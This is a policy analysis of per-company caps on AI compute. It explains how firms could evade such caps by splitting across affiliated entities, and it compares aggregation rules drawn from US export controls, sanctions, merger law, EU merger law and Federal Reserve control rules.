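# Counting Affiliated Companies Together Under Per-Company Limits on AI Compute

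## What a per-company compute cap is and how splitting defeats it

A per-company compute cap limits how much AI compute one company may hold or use. Compute is processing power, which in practice means specialised chips, mainly the graphics processors that Nvidia and AMD sell for training and running AI models. A government can set such a cap in its export licences or domestic law, and a treaty can require member states to do the same.

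Anyone drafting a per-company compute cap has to decide what counts as one company. Under corporate law, almost anyone can create a new company quickly and cheaply, so a firm that has reached the cap can register another company and keep buying compute in that company's name. Spreading compute across several legal entities so that each stays under the cap is called entity splitting. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which specifies which companies' compute the regulator adds together before comparing the total with the cap.

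### What the cap counts

Chips differ in power, so a cap needs a common unit. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for AI training, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. An H100-equivalent is that amount of computing power from any type of chip. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents is therefore about 1.58 billion TPP. TPP is a rough measure that leaves out memory, for example, so Nvidia's later H200 rates about the same as the H100 even though its larger memory makes it better for many models.

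A cap can limit the chips a company owns, the chips it operates, or the compute it uses. In one data centre, these can be three different companies: a leasing company owns the chips, a cloud provider operates them, and an AI developer rents them for a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, noted that separate parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and have access to the compute. It required the owner of the chips to apply for authorisation, and the operator to obtain a separate one if it was a different party. The drafter of a cap has to settle attribution, which means counting a quantity of compute toward a particular company, in full or in part, before any compute can be added up.

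A limit on use must also specify a time period. A developer that runs 300,000 H100s for four months and then switches them off uses as much compute that year as one that runs 100,000 all year. An annual limit on use would treat the two alike, while a limit on holdings could allow only the second.

The argument for capping compute is that it is scarce, physical and closely tied to what AI models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and that the computation used in training is a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It set its largest company ceilings at about the cluster size it expected to be 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. A state more worried about accidents than about foreign rivals could use the same kind of cap to slow every developer, and one worried about concentrated power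 could use it to stop any single firm from pulling far ahead. Companies are also convenient to regulate because they sign the purchase orders, apply for the licences and pay the fines.

Most proposals made on safety grounds apply to training runs or computing clusters rather than to a company's total compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, called in 2023 for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in a single training run. The draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 also caps training runs, and it requires registration and monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large training runs and large clusters but capped neither. The AI Diffusion Rule did set ceilings per company,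 as well as per country, but its purpose was national security. A safety cap on each company's total compute would therefore be largely new, and its drafters would have to borrow their definition of a company from export control or other fields of law.

### Company A and the four routes around the cap

Suppose the law caps every company at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that Company A, an AI developer, wants 300,000. (The size of the cap is realistic. For the last quarter of 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule gave certain approved companies a ceiling of 1,582,500,000 TPP, which is almost exactly 100,000 H100s.)

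Company A registers three subsidiaries, A1, A2 and A3, and each buys 100,000 chips. A itself owns none. A subsidiary is legally a separate person from its shareholder, with its own property and debts, so A1's chips do not belong to A. A regulator that tests each legal person separately finds three companies exactly at the 100,000-chip cap and no breach. Yet all 300,000 chips can sit in one building, on one network, and train one model.

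Lowering the cap barely helps, because A can register more companies. The number it needs is the compute it wants divided by the cap, rounded up, so A needs three companies at a cap of 100,000 chips and six at 50,000. Registering each one in Delaware or England costs about a hundred dollars in official fees and often takes no more than a day or two. These fees are negligible compared with the $5 billion A would spend on the 200,000 chips above a 100,000-chip cap, at an assumed price of $25,000 a chip.

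An aggregation rule deals with this case by counting affiliates together. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same company or person controls both. Control is the power to decide what a company does, whether through shares, contracts, board seats or the company's dependence on its controller. The ultimate parent is the company or person at the top of the chain, whom nobody else controls. Here the ultimate parent is A, and a regulator who adds up everything below A gets 300,000, three times the cap.

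Using ordinary subsidiaries is the least burdensome of the four ways to split, and the easiest to detect. A has to keep separate books and write contracts under which the three companies serve it, but it retains full control and all of the profit. Its published accounts will normally show the subsidiaries, so an inspector with a decent aggregation rule can find them in an afternoon.

A shell company is harder to find. It has little or no business of its own and can hold assets for someone else. A would have the register list a friendly lawyer or a former employee as the shareholder, while A remained the real owner. (The law calls an individual who ultimately owns or controls a company its beneficial owner.) The fees are small, but A takes a large risk. The stand-in has legal title to $2.5 billion worth of chips, and A can hardly sue to recover them without admitting the scheme. Lenders and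 chip suppliers will also ask who is behind the purchase, and a false answer on a licence application can be a crime.

A could also form a consortium with two independent developers, B and C, each with 100,000 of its own to contribute. They might do this through a joint venture, a company that two or more otherwise separate companies own and run. A would then have to share the machine time, the trained model or the decisions, and probably some trade secrets. That makes sense for A only if B and C want much the same model, or will accept money instead of a say in the decisions.

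The remaining option is to rent. A keeps 100,000 chips and rents 100,000 from each of two cloud providers. It avoids the $5 billion purchase, but it pays the providers' margins, runs its models on other people's hardware and may lose the capacity when the contracts end. If the cap counts only the chips a company owns, A can do this openly. However, the cap would also apply to the providers, so at 100,000 chips each would have to rent A its entire fleet. If the law gave cloud providers a higher cap, renting would be by far the easiest way for a large developer to get around its own.

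These routes can be combined, and no list of affiliates will cover every combination. Many laws therefore add an anti-avoidance clause, which lets regulators disregard arrangements made mainly to escape the rule. Such a clause supports an aggregation rule but cannot replace it, because a regulator still needs to know what the total would have been without the arrangement.

### The ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

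The AI Diffusion Rule is the most complete official attempt so far to ration AI chips by company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule kept the strict controls on China and other arms-embargoed countries, gave companies from 18 close US partners fairly unrestricted access, and set quantity limits for the large group of countries in between.

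Sellers needed no licence to ship up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, to any one "ultimate consignee" in a calendar year. The ultimate consignee was "the entity that has ownership over the items". The agency had anticipated that a buyer might split its purchases among several sellers, so all shipments to the same owner counted toward the same limit, even if they travelled through different intermediaries. The licence exception also excluded sales through distributors. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to the agency within 30 days.

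The rule's preamble describes adding up a company's purchases from different sellers, but it doesn't describe adding up the purchases of ten buyers under one parent. The agency did have to trace the chain of ownership to decide whether a company could buy at all, because a buyer lost the exception if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. It had good reason to check, since the preamble cites credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

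On that reading, Company A could have acquired its 300,000 H100s through 177 subsidiaries, each buying its limit of 1,700 in the same year. The limit applied to a year's purchases, not to the total a company held, so 59 subsidiaries buying for three years would also have been enough. Each country also had a ceiling of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027, which the agency could double for governments that gave security assurances. The agency counted licensed chips toward that ceiling, so purchases under the small-order exception seem to have fallen outside it.

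Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, which meant accepting security conditions and a review by several government departments. A "national" validated user had a separate ceiling in each country where it was approved, so a company approved in three countries could have held three times as much without splitting. The ceiling started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose in steps to 5,064 million (320,000) in 2027. Chips held under it did not count toward the country's own allocation, and several validated users could operate in one country, each with a full ceiling. Chips that a user resold stopped counting toward its ceiling, so selling them to a sister company would have freed room for new ones, provided that the sister had permission to receive the old ones.

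The "universal" validated users, companies from the United States and the 18 partners, had limits on where they could place their AI computing power but no ceiling on the total. They could place at most 25% of it outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one of those outside countries. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total at home. The agency applied these percentages to more than the single legal entity. The conditions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, count the chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities".

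Every extra affiliate counts against a company under a fixed cap, but some affiliates can help it comply with a percentage limit. Say A's group has 300,000 chips, of which A3 holds 100,000 outside the partner countries. That is 33%, over the 25% limit. If A can present A3 as unaffiliated, its share abroad falls to zero, so A has the same reason to hide an affiliate as under a fixed cap. But A could also comply by acquiring a company with 100,000 chips at home. The share would then be 100,000 out of 400,000, exactly 25%, though A would have to spread the foreign chips over at least four countries to respect the 7% limit. An inspector should therefore check the affiliates a company has counted as well as look for those it has left out.

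These provisions were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in its account of a later finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of the rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same measure introduced a control on remote access whose threshold applies to a data centre, or a set of linked ones, instead of a company. The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of how capable drafters defined a company, but we can only guess how buyers would have responded.

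### The limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese buyer

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In early March, officials were discussing a simpler cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable MI325 chips counting toward the same limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). That was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies, had privately told Nvidia they wanted, which would give such firms a motive to buy more chips under another company's name.

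The Commerce Department seems to have put this number in its licences. Reuters reported in May that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* puts the limit at 75,000 H200s for each cleared customer. Those customers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, along with several distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. The reports leave open whether chips that a distributor resells also count against the final buyer's limit. If they don't, Alibaba could use its own allowance and then buy another 75,000 chips through a distributor.

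Later figures do not fit a uniform limit. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on the same records, breaks down part of the total, which covers December 2025 to May 2026. Alibaba had approval for 75,000 chips, the reported limit, and Tencent for 150,000, twice that limit. Baidu had approval for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) puts the allowances of ByteDance and Tencent at up to 100,000 each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

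Tencent's 150,000 could mean that officials dropped the limit for some buyers. It could also reflect two separate allowances, one for each chipmaker or one for each of two Tencent companies, or a direct purchase plus one through a distributor. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. In the first case the government chose to allow more chips, while in the others the cap failed to count related purchases together. The overall total also suggests that some buyers were allowed more than 75,000 chips. Reaching 879,000 under that limit would take at least twelve buyers, even if each took the maximum, and Alibaba is the only one of the four named buyers whose approval matches 75,000.

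The 75,000-chip cap went from proposal to licence term, with at least one apparent exception, but no buyer is known to have come near it. Beijing had told Chinese firms to pause their orders, and a Commerce Department official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, which makes the cap irrelevant.

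### How well each text would have resisted splitting

The table applies each text to Company A and its 300,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that A is in a country where the text applies and that officials read the words literally.

| Text | Who counts as the company | What officials add together | What A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, small orders | The entity that owns the chips | One year's shipments from all sellers | 177 subsidiaries for one year, or 59 for three |
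| Diffusion Rule, national validated users (late 2025) | Each approved company, in each country | Chips installed in that country | Approval in three countries, or three approved subsidiaries in one |
| Diffusion Rule, universal validated users | The entity with its parents and subsidiaries | Chips owned across the group | Nothing, since only location is limited |
| 75,000-chip limit | Each "Chinese company" or customer, with no published definition | Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325s | Four buyers whom officials treat as separate |

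The small-order exception has the weakest wording, though purchases through 177 subsidiaries would have been hard to miss. Sellers had to notify the agency of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and every buyer had to file a certificate. An official who sorted those filings by ultimate parent would have seen the pattern. It is less clear what the official could have done about it, since each purchase was within the limit on its own.

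For the national validated users and the Chinese licences, most of the protection came from officials' discretion. A government that approves each buyer by name can refuse A2 because it has already approved A1, however the rules define a company. Validated users also had to report twice a year on the chips of all their parents and subsidiaries, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the conditions, so the agency would have had figures for the whole group. But reviewers can only use their discretion well if they know who is applying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose Republican chairman released the licence records, alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. A cap for a whole industry could not rely on case-by-case review, because thousands of companies would be buying chips without individual approval.

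The best wording in the set is the one for universal validated users, where it applies to a limit on location. In an actual compute cap, "the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities" would catch A if the inspector started from A, because A1, A2 and A3 are all its subsidiaries. But if the inspector started from A1, the literal total would be only 100,000 chips, because A1 has 100,000 chips, no subsidiaries, and a parent that owns no chips directly. The phrase does not mention sister companies, so it leaves out A2 and A3. A regulator could argue that a parent's chips include those it holds through other subsidiaries, and might well win, but a company with $5 billion at stake would litigate the point.

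The drafters could have used better language from another part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. An exception for chip manufacturing, one of the few pieces that the government kept in November 2026, defines a commercial firm as including "its subsidiary and parent firms, and other subsidiaries of the same parent". That definition would close the gap. The validated-user conditions also contain a test for independent parties who cooperate, which adds together the stakes of investors who have "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". However, this test is used only to decide which small Chinese and other restricted shareholdings a company may leave unreported, and not to count chips. The conditions also give no percentage of shares at which one company becomes another's subsidiary, so a firm that sold half of A3 to a friendly investor could argue that A3 had left the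 group.

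## Setting an ownership threshold for affiliates

The simplest way to close that gap is to write a percentage into the law. If A owns at least that share of another company, the company is A's affiliate and the regulator counts all of its compute toward A's total; otherwise, the regulator counts none. Lawyers call this a bright line because anyone with the share register can apply it without judging who really runs the company. US export controls, sanctions and merger law all draw such a line at 50%. They differ in whose stakes they add together and in whether they count up a chain of ownership or only down it, and the merger version suits a cap best.

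### The Commerce Department's 50% rule

The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that exporters may supply only with a licence, because US officials see them as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Until September 2025, a listing did not cover a company's legally distinct subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security listed them too. The agency had to keep publishing additions to the list, and it worried that listed companies could get around the ban by creating new firms to buy for them, the same entity splitting that could be used to get around a cap.

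On 29 September 2025, the agency introduced its Affiliates Rule. If listed parties owned 50% or more of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, that company now faced the same restrictions as its owners. The text in the Federal Register (2025) gives an example in which one listed company owns 35% of an unlisted firm and another listed company owns 15%. The agency adds the two stakes, gets 50% and restricts the firm. If that firm owns 50% of a fourth company, the agency restricts the fourth company as well. The compliance-data company Kharon says the count "resets" at each level. Once listed parties own 50% of the firm, the agency treats it as a fully restricted owner, even though outsiders hold the other half.

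Restrictions on a listed company extend to the companies it owns, but not to its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. The agency only advises sellers to take extra care with parents and with companies in which listed parties hold a large minority stake.

The agency borrowed the 50% test from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions. The Treasury had used the test since 2008. Until August 2014, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised that a company fell outside the test if several sanctioned parties owned it but each held less than half, so two sanctioned businessmen could have owned 49% each. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) ended this by adding their stakes together.

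The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 under a trade deal in which China paused its new export controls on rare earths, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues' *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The suspension covered affiliates of listed companies from every country. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was due to return automatically after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain US companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

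The pause came out of trade bargaining, so it isn't evidence that the 50% test failed. The test was also in force for only six weeks, which is too short to show that it worked, especially because a temporary licence exempted many sales to allied countries and to joint ventures with US or allied companies.

### Counting up to the ultimate parent and back down

Counting only downwards makes sense for a blacklist because the government has made a finding about the listed company, not about its parent, and wants to stop the listed company from buying through companies it owns. A cap involves no such finding, and the regulator needs the total for the whole group. It may have to start from any member, usually the one that bought the chips. Counting only downwards from A1 would miss A2 and A3, the same gap as in the validated-user conditions.

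US merger law counts affiliated companies together. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions. If each company were counted separately, a large one could stay under the Act's size thresholds by buying through a small subsidiary. To prevent this, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* treats a whole group as one "person", consisting of an ultimate parent and everything it controls, directly or indirectly. An official example includes "all related corporations under common control", which covers sister companies.

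"Control" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. A company controls a corporation if it holds 50% or more of the voting shares or has the contractual power to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership or other unincorporated business if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business closes.

A compute regulator could use the same method. It would start with the company that holds the chips, move up to an owner with at least 50%, and repeat until no owner further up holds that much. It would then work down from the top owner, adding every company in which members of the group together hold at least 50%, until no more companies qualify, and add up the group's chips. Whether the regulator starts from A1, A2 or A3, it would reach A and count 300,000 chips.

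Inspectors have to combine a group's stakes when they trace ownership up from a company, as well as when they trace it down from the parent. Suppose A1 owns 30% of a new company, A4, and A2 owns 25%. An inspector who starts from A4 and looks for a single majority shareholder will find none, and will wrongly conclude that A4 is independent. The inspector should first group A4's shareholders by ultimate parent and add up their stakes, which shows that A's group holds 55%.

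However, a cap should add up only the stakes held under the same ultimate parent, unless the law has a separate test for independent owners who act together. The Affiliates Rule also adds up the stakes of unrelated owners, which works for a blacklist because every owner in the sum is a restricted party. Under a cap, every company is subject to the limit, so the same sum would come to 100% for almost any firm and would not show which group the firm belongs to.

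Drafters also have to choose between "50% or more" and "more than 50%", and the first is safer. The merger rules use "50% or more", so if two unrelated companies each own half of a third, both are treated as its ultimate parents. A cap with that wording would count the third company's chips toward both groups, so it would need separate rules for joint ventures. With "more than 50%", the chips would count toward neither parent, and any two developers could keep 100,000 chips outside their own caps by forming an equally owned company.

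### Chains of partial ownership

Now suppose A owns 50% of A1, and A1 owns 50% of A2, which holds 100,000 chips. Outside investors own the rest of both companies. There are two ways to work out A's position.

Multiplying the stakes (0.5 × 0.5) gives A a 25% interest in A2. Under a 50% threshold, A2 would not be an affiliate and none of its chips would count toward A's total. If the law instead counted chips in proportion to ownership, 25,000 of A2's chips would count toward A's total.

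Level-by-level counting gives a different answer. A holds 50% of A1, so A1 belongs to A's group. A1 holds 50% of A2, so A2 does too, and A is responsible for all 100,000 chips. Both the Affiliates Rule and the merger rules work this way. In one official merger example, a company has half of the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership receives a third of another business's profits. Multiplication gives the company a third of that business's profits, but the rules credit it with the full two thirds that the partnerships receive, and so treat it as controlling the business.

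Multiplying the ownership stakes shows roughly how much of A2's profit reaches A. Counting level by level shows whether A can choose A2's directors, which matters more for a cap because those directors decide what A2's chips are used for. A majority of one share at each level usually lets A choose A1's board, which then chooses A2's.

A company could also escape a threshold based on multiplied stakes while spending less of its own money. If A2 has no debt and spent $2.5 billion on its chips, then A1 contributed $1.25 billion and A contributed half of that, $625 million. Another layer of half-owned companies would cut A's contribution to about $313 million and its multiplied interest to 12.5%. A would have the same control of the chips in both cases, as long as it kept the extra share at every level.

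But level-by-level counting can miss large interests. Suppose A owns 49% of A1, A1 owns 60% of A2, and A owns the other 40% of A2 directly. A1 falls just short of the threshold, so the regulator ignores A1's stake and credits A with only 40% of A2. Yet A's multiplied interest is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40, or 69.4%. The Treasury's sanctions test has the same weakness. If sanctioned persons own less than 50% of a company, the test ignores that company's holdings, which are "not, for example, attributed pro rata" to those owners, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains.

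A drafter can require both calculations and treat A2 as an affiliate if either reaches 50%. This will sometimes count compute toward A's limit when someone else directs it, for example if a single rival owns the other 51% of A1. A should be able to ask for an exemption in that case, but it should have to show who directs the compute.

### How companies stay below the line

Under a fixed ownership threshold, a small share sale can remove all of an affiliate's chips from a company's total. Suppose the threshold is 50% and A owns exactly 50% of A2, a company with no debt whose only assets are 100,000 chips worth $2.5 billion. If A sells one thousandth of A2 for $2.5 million, its stake falls to 49.9% and none of A2's chips count toward A's total. If the other shares are spread among many small investors, A will probably still choose the board, so the law also needs a test for control below 50%.

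A gives up more when it goes from full ownership to 49.9%. To bring its count down from 300,000 chips to 100,000, A must sell just over half of both A2 and A3, together worth $5 billion. It gets about $2.5 billion for the shares, but gives up half of the profits from two thirds of its chips. Borrowing makes this easier. If A2 and A3 finance 80% of their chips with loans, their shares are worth only $1 billion, and A needs outsiders to buy about $500 million of them. The threshold therefore makes A give up something real, as long as the buyers are genuine investors and not friends who have privately promised to vote as A asks.

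A company can also stay under the threshold by splitting a block of shares among several holders. If the holders are A's own subsidiaries, adding together all stakes under the same ultimate parent prevents this, but trusts are harder to deal with. In a letter to the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which administers the merger rules), a lawyer recorded its staff's view of a company in which four trusts, all with the same individual as trustee, together held more than 50%. The staff concluded that nobody controlled the company and that it was its own ultimate parent. A could copy this arrangement by placing its shares in A2 in four trusts, with a friendly lawyer as trustee of all four.

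The answer changes if someone can replace the trustees. In an informal interpretation, Shaffer (2024), a member of the FTC's staff, added the holdings of two trusts together because one woman could remove and replace the trustees of both. Shaffer also added the holdings of the woman's husband, since the merger rules treat a married couple and their minor children as one person. A cap could go further and add together all the holdings that a single trustee votes. That would catch the four trusts, but it would also combine the holdings of unrelated clients of any bank that acts as trustee for many families, so professional trustees would need an exception.

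Companies can also separate voting rights from profits. Under the merger rules, control of a corporation depends on voting shares. A could therefore hold 49% of A2's votes and take 90% of its profits through non-voting shares, and A2 would stay outside its group unless A could appoint half the directors. A would choose to set up A2 as a corporation, because the same 90% share of profits would put a partnership inside the group.

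A test based on the value of shares has the opposite weakness, since it can miss someone who controls a company but owns little of it. For example, a founder with special shares can hold 10% of a company's value and 60% of its votes. The Affiliates Rule has a similar weakness because, as Kharon notes, it covers companies that listed parties own but not those they only control.

The rule should measure votes, profits and rights to assets separately and use the highest figure. US sanctions on Russian oil projects offer a precedent, since the Treasury directive, as OFAC describes it, applies at 33% of ownership or a majority of the voting interests. The calculation should also treat options and convertible shares as if the holder had already exercised or converted them. US merger law exempts their purchase from notification while they carry no vote, which is reasonable for a merger filing. Under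 a compute cap, the same exemption would let A hold a right to take over A2 at any moment without counting A2's chips.

### Certainty, cost and the choice of threshold

Despite these weaknesses, a fixed percentage has large practical advantages. A company can work out whether a deal would cross the threshold before signing it, and two inspectors with the same share register should reach the same result. Companies can also adopt the test without waiting for a regulator. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* reports that, a month before the Affiliates Rule, the AI developer Anthropic had decided to cut ties with companies more than 50% owned by a parent in China.

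The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year and estimated that each would take 29.4 minutes, which comes to about 120 hours of paperwork across all companies. The larger burden is finding out who owns each customer. Sellers are liable even if they did not know that a listed party owned half of the buyer, and no screening tool has complete ownership data, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out. Thea Kendler, a former senior export-control official, told Axios that even companies outside sensitive industries that did no business with China would have to do these checks.

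A compute cap should avoid most of this cost. The Affiliates Rule makes a seller investigate another company's ownership, while a cap can require A to report its own shareholdings, which it already knows. The regulator would still have to catch false reports, but an honest company would have little extra to do.

The Affiliates Rule's treatment of stakes of unknown size is worth copying. A seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must obtain a licence or find an applicable exception before shipping. A compute cap could similarly count a company's chips toward the limit of any known part-owner until that owner proves that its stake is below the threshold. Otherwise A would gain by keeping poor records.

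The threshold could also be lower than 50%, and the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on whether its own should be lower. Other US rules use lower figures. eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a definition from the rules on foreign investment, sets the threshold at 25% of the votes in a US business. A telecommunications rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and definitions* counts one entity as owned by another at 10% of equity or votes. The table shows what each threshold would mean for a cap, assuming that A2 and A3 are worth $5 billion and have no debt.

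| Threshold | Most unrelated owners who could each answer for the same chips | What outsiders must own of A2 and A3 for A to escape | Smallest multiplied interest that counts in full after two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | More than $4.5 billion | 1% |
| 25% | 4 | More than $3.75 billion | 6.25% |
| 50% | 2 | More than $2.5 billion | 25% |

A lower threshold makes splitting less attractive, because A has to give up more of each company. At a 10% threshold, A would keep so little of A2 and A3 that it might as well rent its extra compute. But a low threshold works poorly with level-by-level counting, as the last column shows. If A owned 10% of a firm that owned 10% of A2, all 100,000 chips would count toward A's limit, even though A would hold only a 1% interest in A2.

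Low thresholds also group unrelated companies. Suppose a pension fund owns 10% of two rival developers, each with 60,000 chips. At a 10% threshold, the fund counts as a parent of both, and the group's 120,000 chips exceed the cap. Yet the developers may never have shared machines or plans, and the fund may have no say in what either of them trains. A 25% threshold would produce fewer such cases, but it would still group several start-ups if one venture investor owned a quarter of each.

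The 50% threshold is therefore the best of the three for automatically counting all of an affiliate's compute toward the group's cap. The lower figures are more useful as triggers for disclosure. A cap could require companies to report every stake of 10% or more and let the regulator examine those above 25% and decide whether to include the company in the group. Officials can make similar adjustments under the Affiliates Rule by individually listing a company that falls below 50% or exempting one above it. If A sold down to 49.9% of A2, the regulator would at least know about the stake and could ask A who else had a say in running A2.

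## Catching control without majority ownership

Once A has cut its stake in A2 to 49.9%, an inspector can no longer tell from the share register who controls A2's compute. A may still choose A2's directors, rent all of its machine time and hold the loan that paid for its chips. EU merger law and US banking law both cover such cases with a test of who makes a company's decisions. Under such a test, A2 stays in A's group as long as A decides what A2's chips are used for. But an official has to read the contracts and judge who makes the decisions, which takes time and makes the outcome uncertain.

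### Decisive influence in EU merger law

The European Commission reviews large mergers, so EU law has to define when one company has gained control of another. Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, 2004) defines control as rights, contracts or other means that confer "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a business. The possibility is enough, so the Commission does not have to prove that an owner ever gave an order. Several means can also be counted together, so a 30% stake, a loan and a supply contract may amount to control even if none of them would alone.

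A minority stake can confer decisive influence if the other shareholders are scattered. Under the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), officials look at turnout at past shareholder meetings to see whether the largest holder is likely to win the votes. If the owners of the other 50.1% of A2 usually cast only half of their votes, A has 49.9 of every 74.95 votes cast, or about two thirds. A can then elect the directors it wants, even if it has sold just enough shares to fall below 50%.

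Control is harder to establish when it rests on commercial dependence. Under an earlier Commission notice, which Lexploria reproduces, "very important long-term supply agreements or credits" could give a supplier or customer control, but only in exceptional cases and together with "structural links". On that view, a cloud provider that only rents chips to a developer does not control it, however much the developer needs the chips, but one that also holds a large block of the developer's shares might control it.

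When the Commission adds up a group's turnover, to see whether a deal is large enough to review, it uses a more mechanical test. Article 5(4) starts from the company concerned and adds every business in which that company, directly or indirectly, has any of these:

- more than half of the capital or business assets
- the power to exercise more than half of the votes
- the power to appoint more than half of the board
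- the right to manage the business's affairs

It then adds any parent with such powers over the company, that parent's other subsidiaries, and businesses over which group members hold the powers jointly. As with the US merger rules, an inspector who starts with A1 can use the list to identify A's whole group, including A4, in which A1 and A2 together hold a majority.

According to the Commission's notice, economic dependence can amount to control under Article 3 but does not bring a company into the group under Article 5(4). Article 5(4) requires a minority owner to have clear power over most of the votes or board seats. That test makes sense for mergers, because companies must calculate their turnover before they know whether they have to file. A compute cap gives companies a much stronger reason to arrange their affairs around Article 5(4)'s list, since A has $5 billion worth of chips at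 stake. A drafter could use Article 5(4) for routine counting, with "half or more" in place of "more than half", and reserve Article 3's decisive influence test for the cases it misses.

### The Federal Reserve's tiers

The Bank Holding Company Act puts any company that controls a US bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve and restricts its other business. Many investors therefore want the largest stake they can hold without having control, much as A wants A2's chips without having them count toward its limit. Under the Act, an investor controls a company if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

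For decades, outsiders had trouble finding out what the Federal Reserve counted as a controlling influence. Webinar slides by the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) quote a description of the answer as something "discovered … through supplication" to a specialist with a long apprenticeship, and Federal Reserve staff had conceded that many of the standards were unpublished. In 2020, the Federal Reserve's rule *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* turned most of these standards into written presumptions. The larger an investor's voting stake, the weaker its other ties to the company can be before the Federal Reserve presumes control.

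| Investor's voting stake | Business ties that raise the presumption, as a share of the company's annual revenues or expenses | Other ties that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | None | Half or more of the board |
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more | A quarter of the board, the chief executive or more than one senior manager, or contract rights that significantly restrict the company's discretion |
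| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more, or any on terms that are not market terms | As above, plus more than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more | As above, plus any senior manager or the chair of the board |
| 25% or more | Not needed | Not needed, since the investor has control |

An investor is presumed to control a company, regardless of its voting stake, if it holds a third or more of the company's total equity, runs the company under a management agreement, or consolidates the company in its own accounts. Another note by Mayer Brown (2020) describes the consolidation test as a sharp break with earlier practice. A compute regulator should copy that test, because the investor's auditors will already have done most of the work.

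Covington's *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020) notes that the Federal Reserve measures business ties only against the revenues and expenses of the company that received the investment. The law firm Troutman (2020) welcomed this because it gives investors more leeway, but it is also the right measure of dependence. A $1 billion contract may be a tiny share of a large cloud provider's revenue but half of a young developer's costs, so the developer will find it hard to refuse the provider's requests.

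Under these rules, A would control A2 outright with a 49.9% stake. Even with a 24% stake, A would be presumed to control A2 if it provided 2% of A2's revenue. A could rent all of A2's chips and avoid the presumption only by cutting its stake below 5%, which would then be worth less than $125 million if A2 has no debt.

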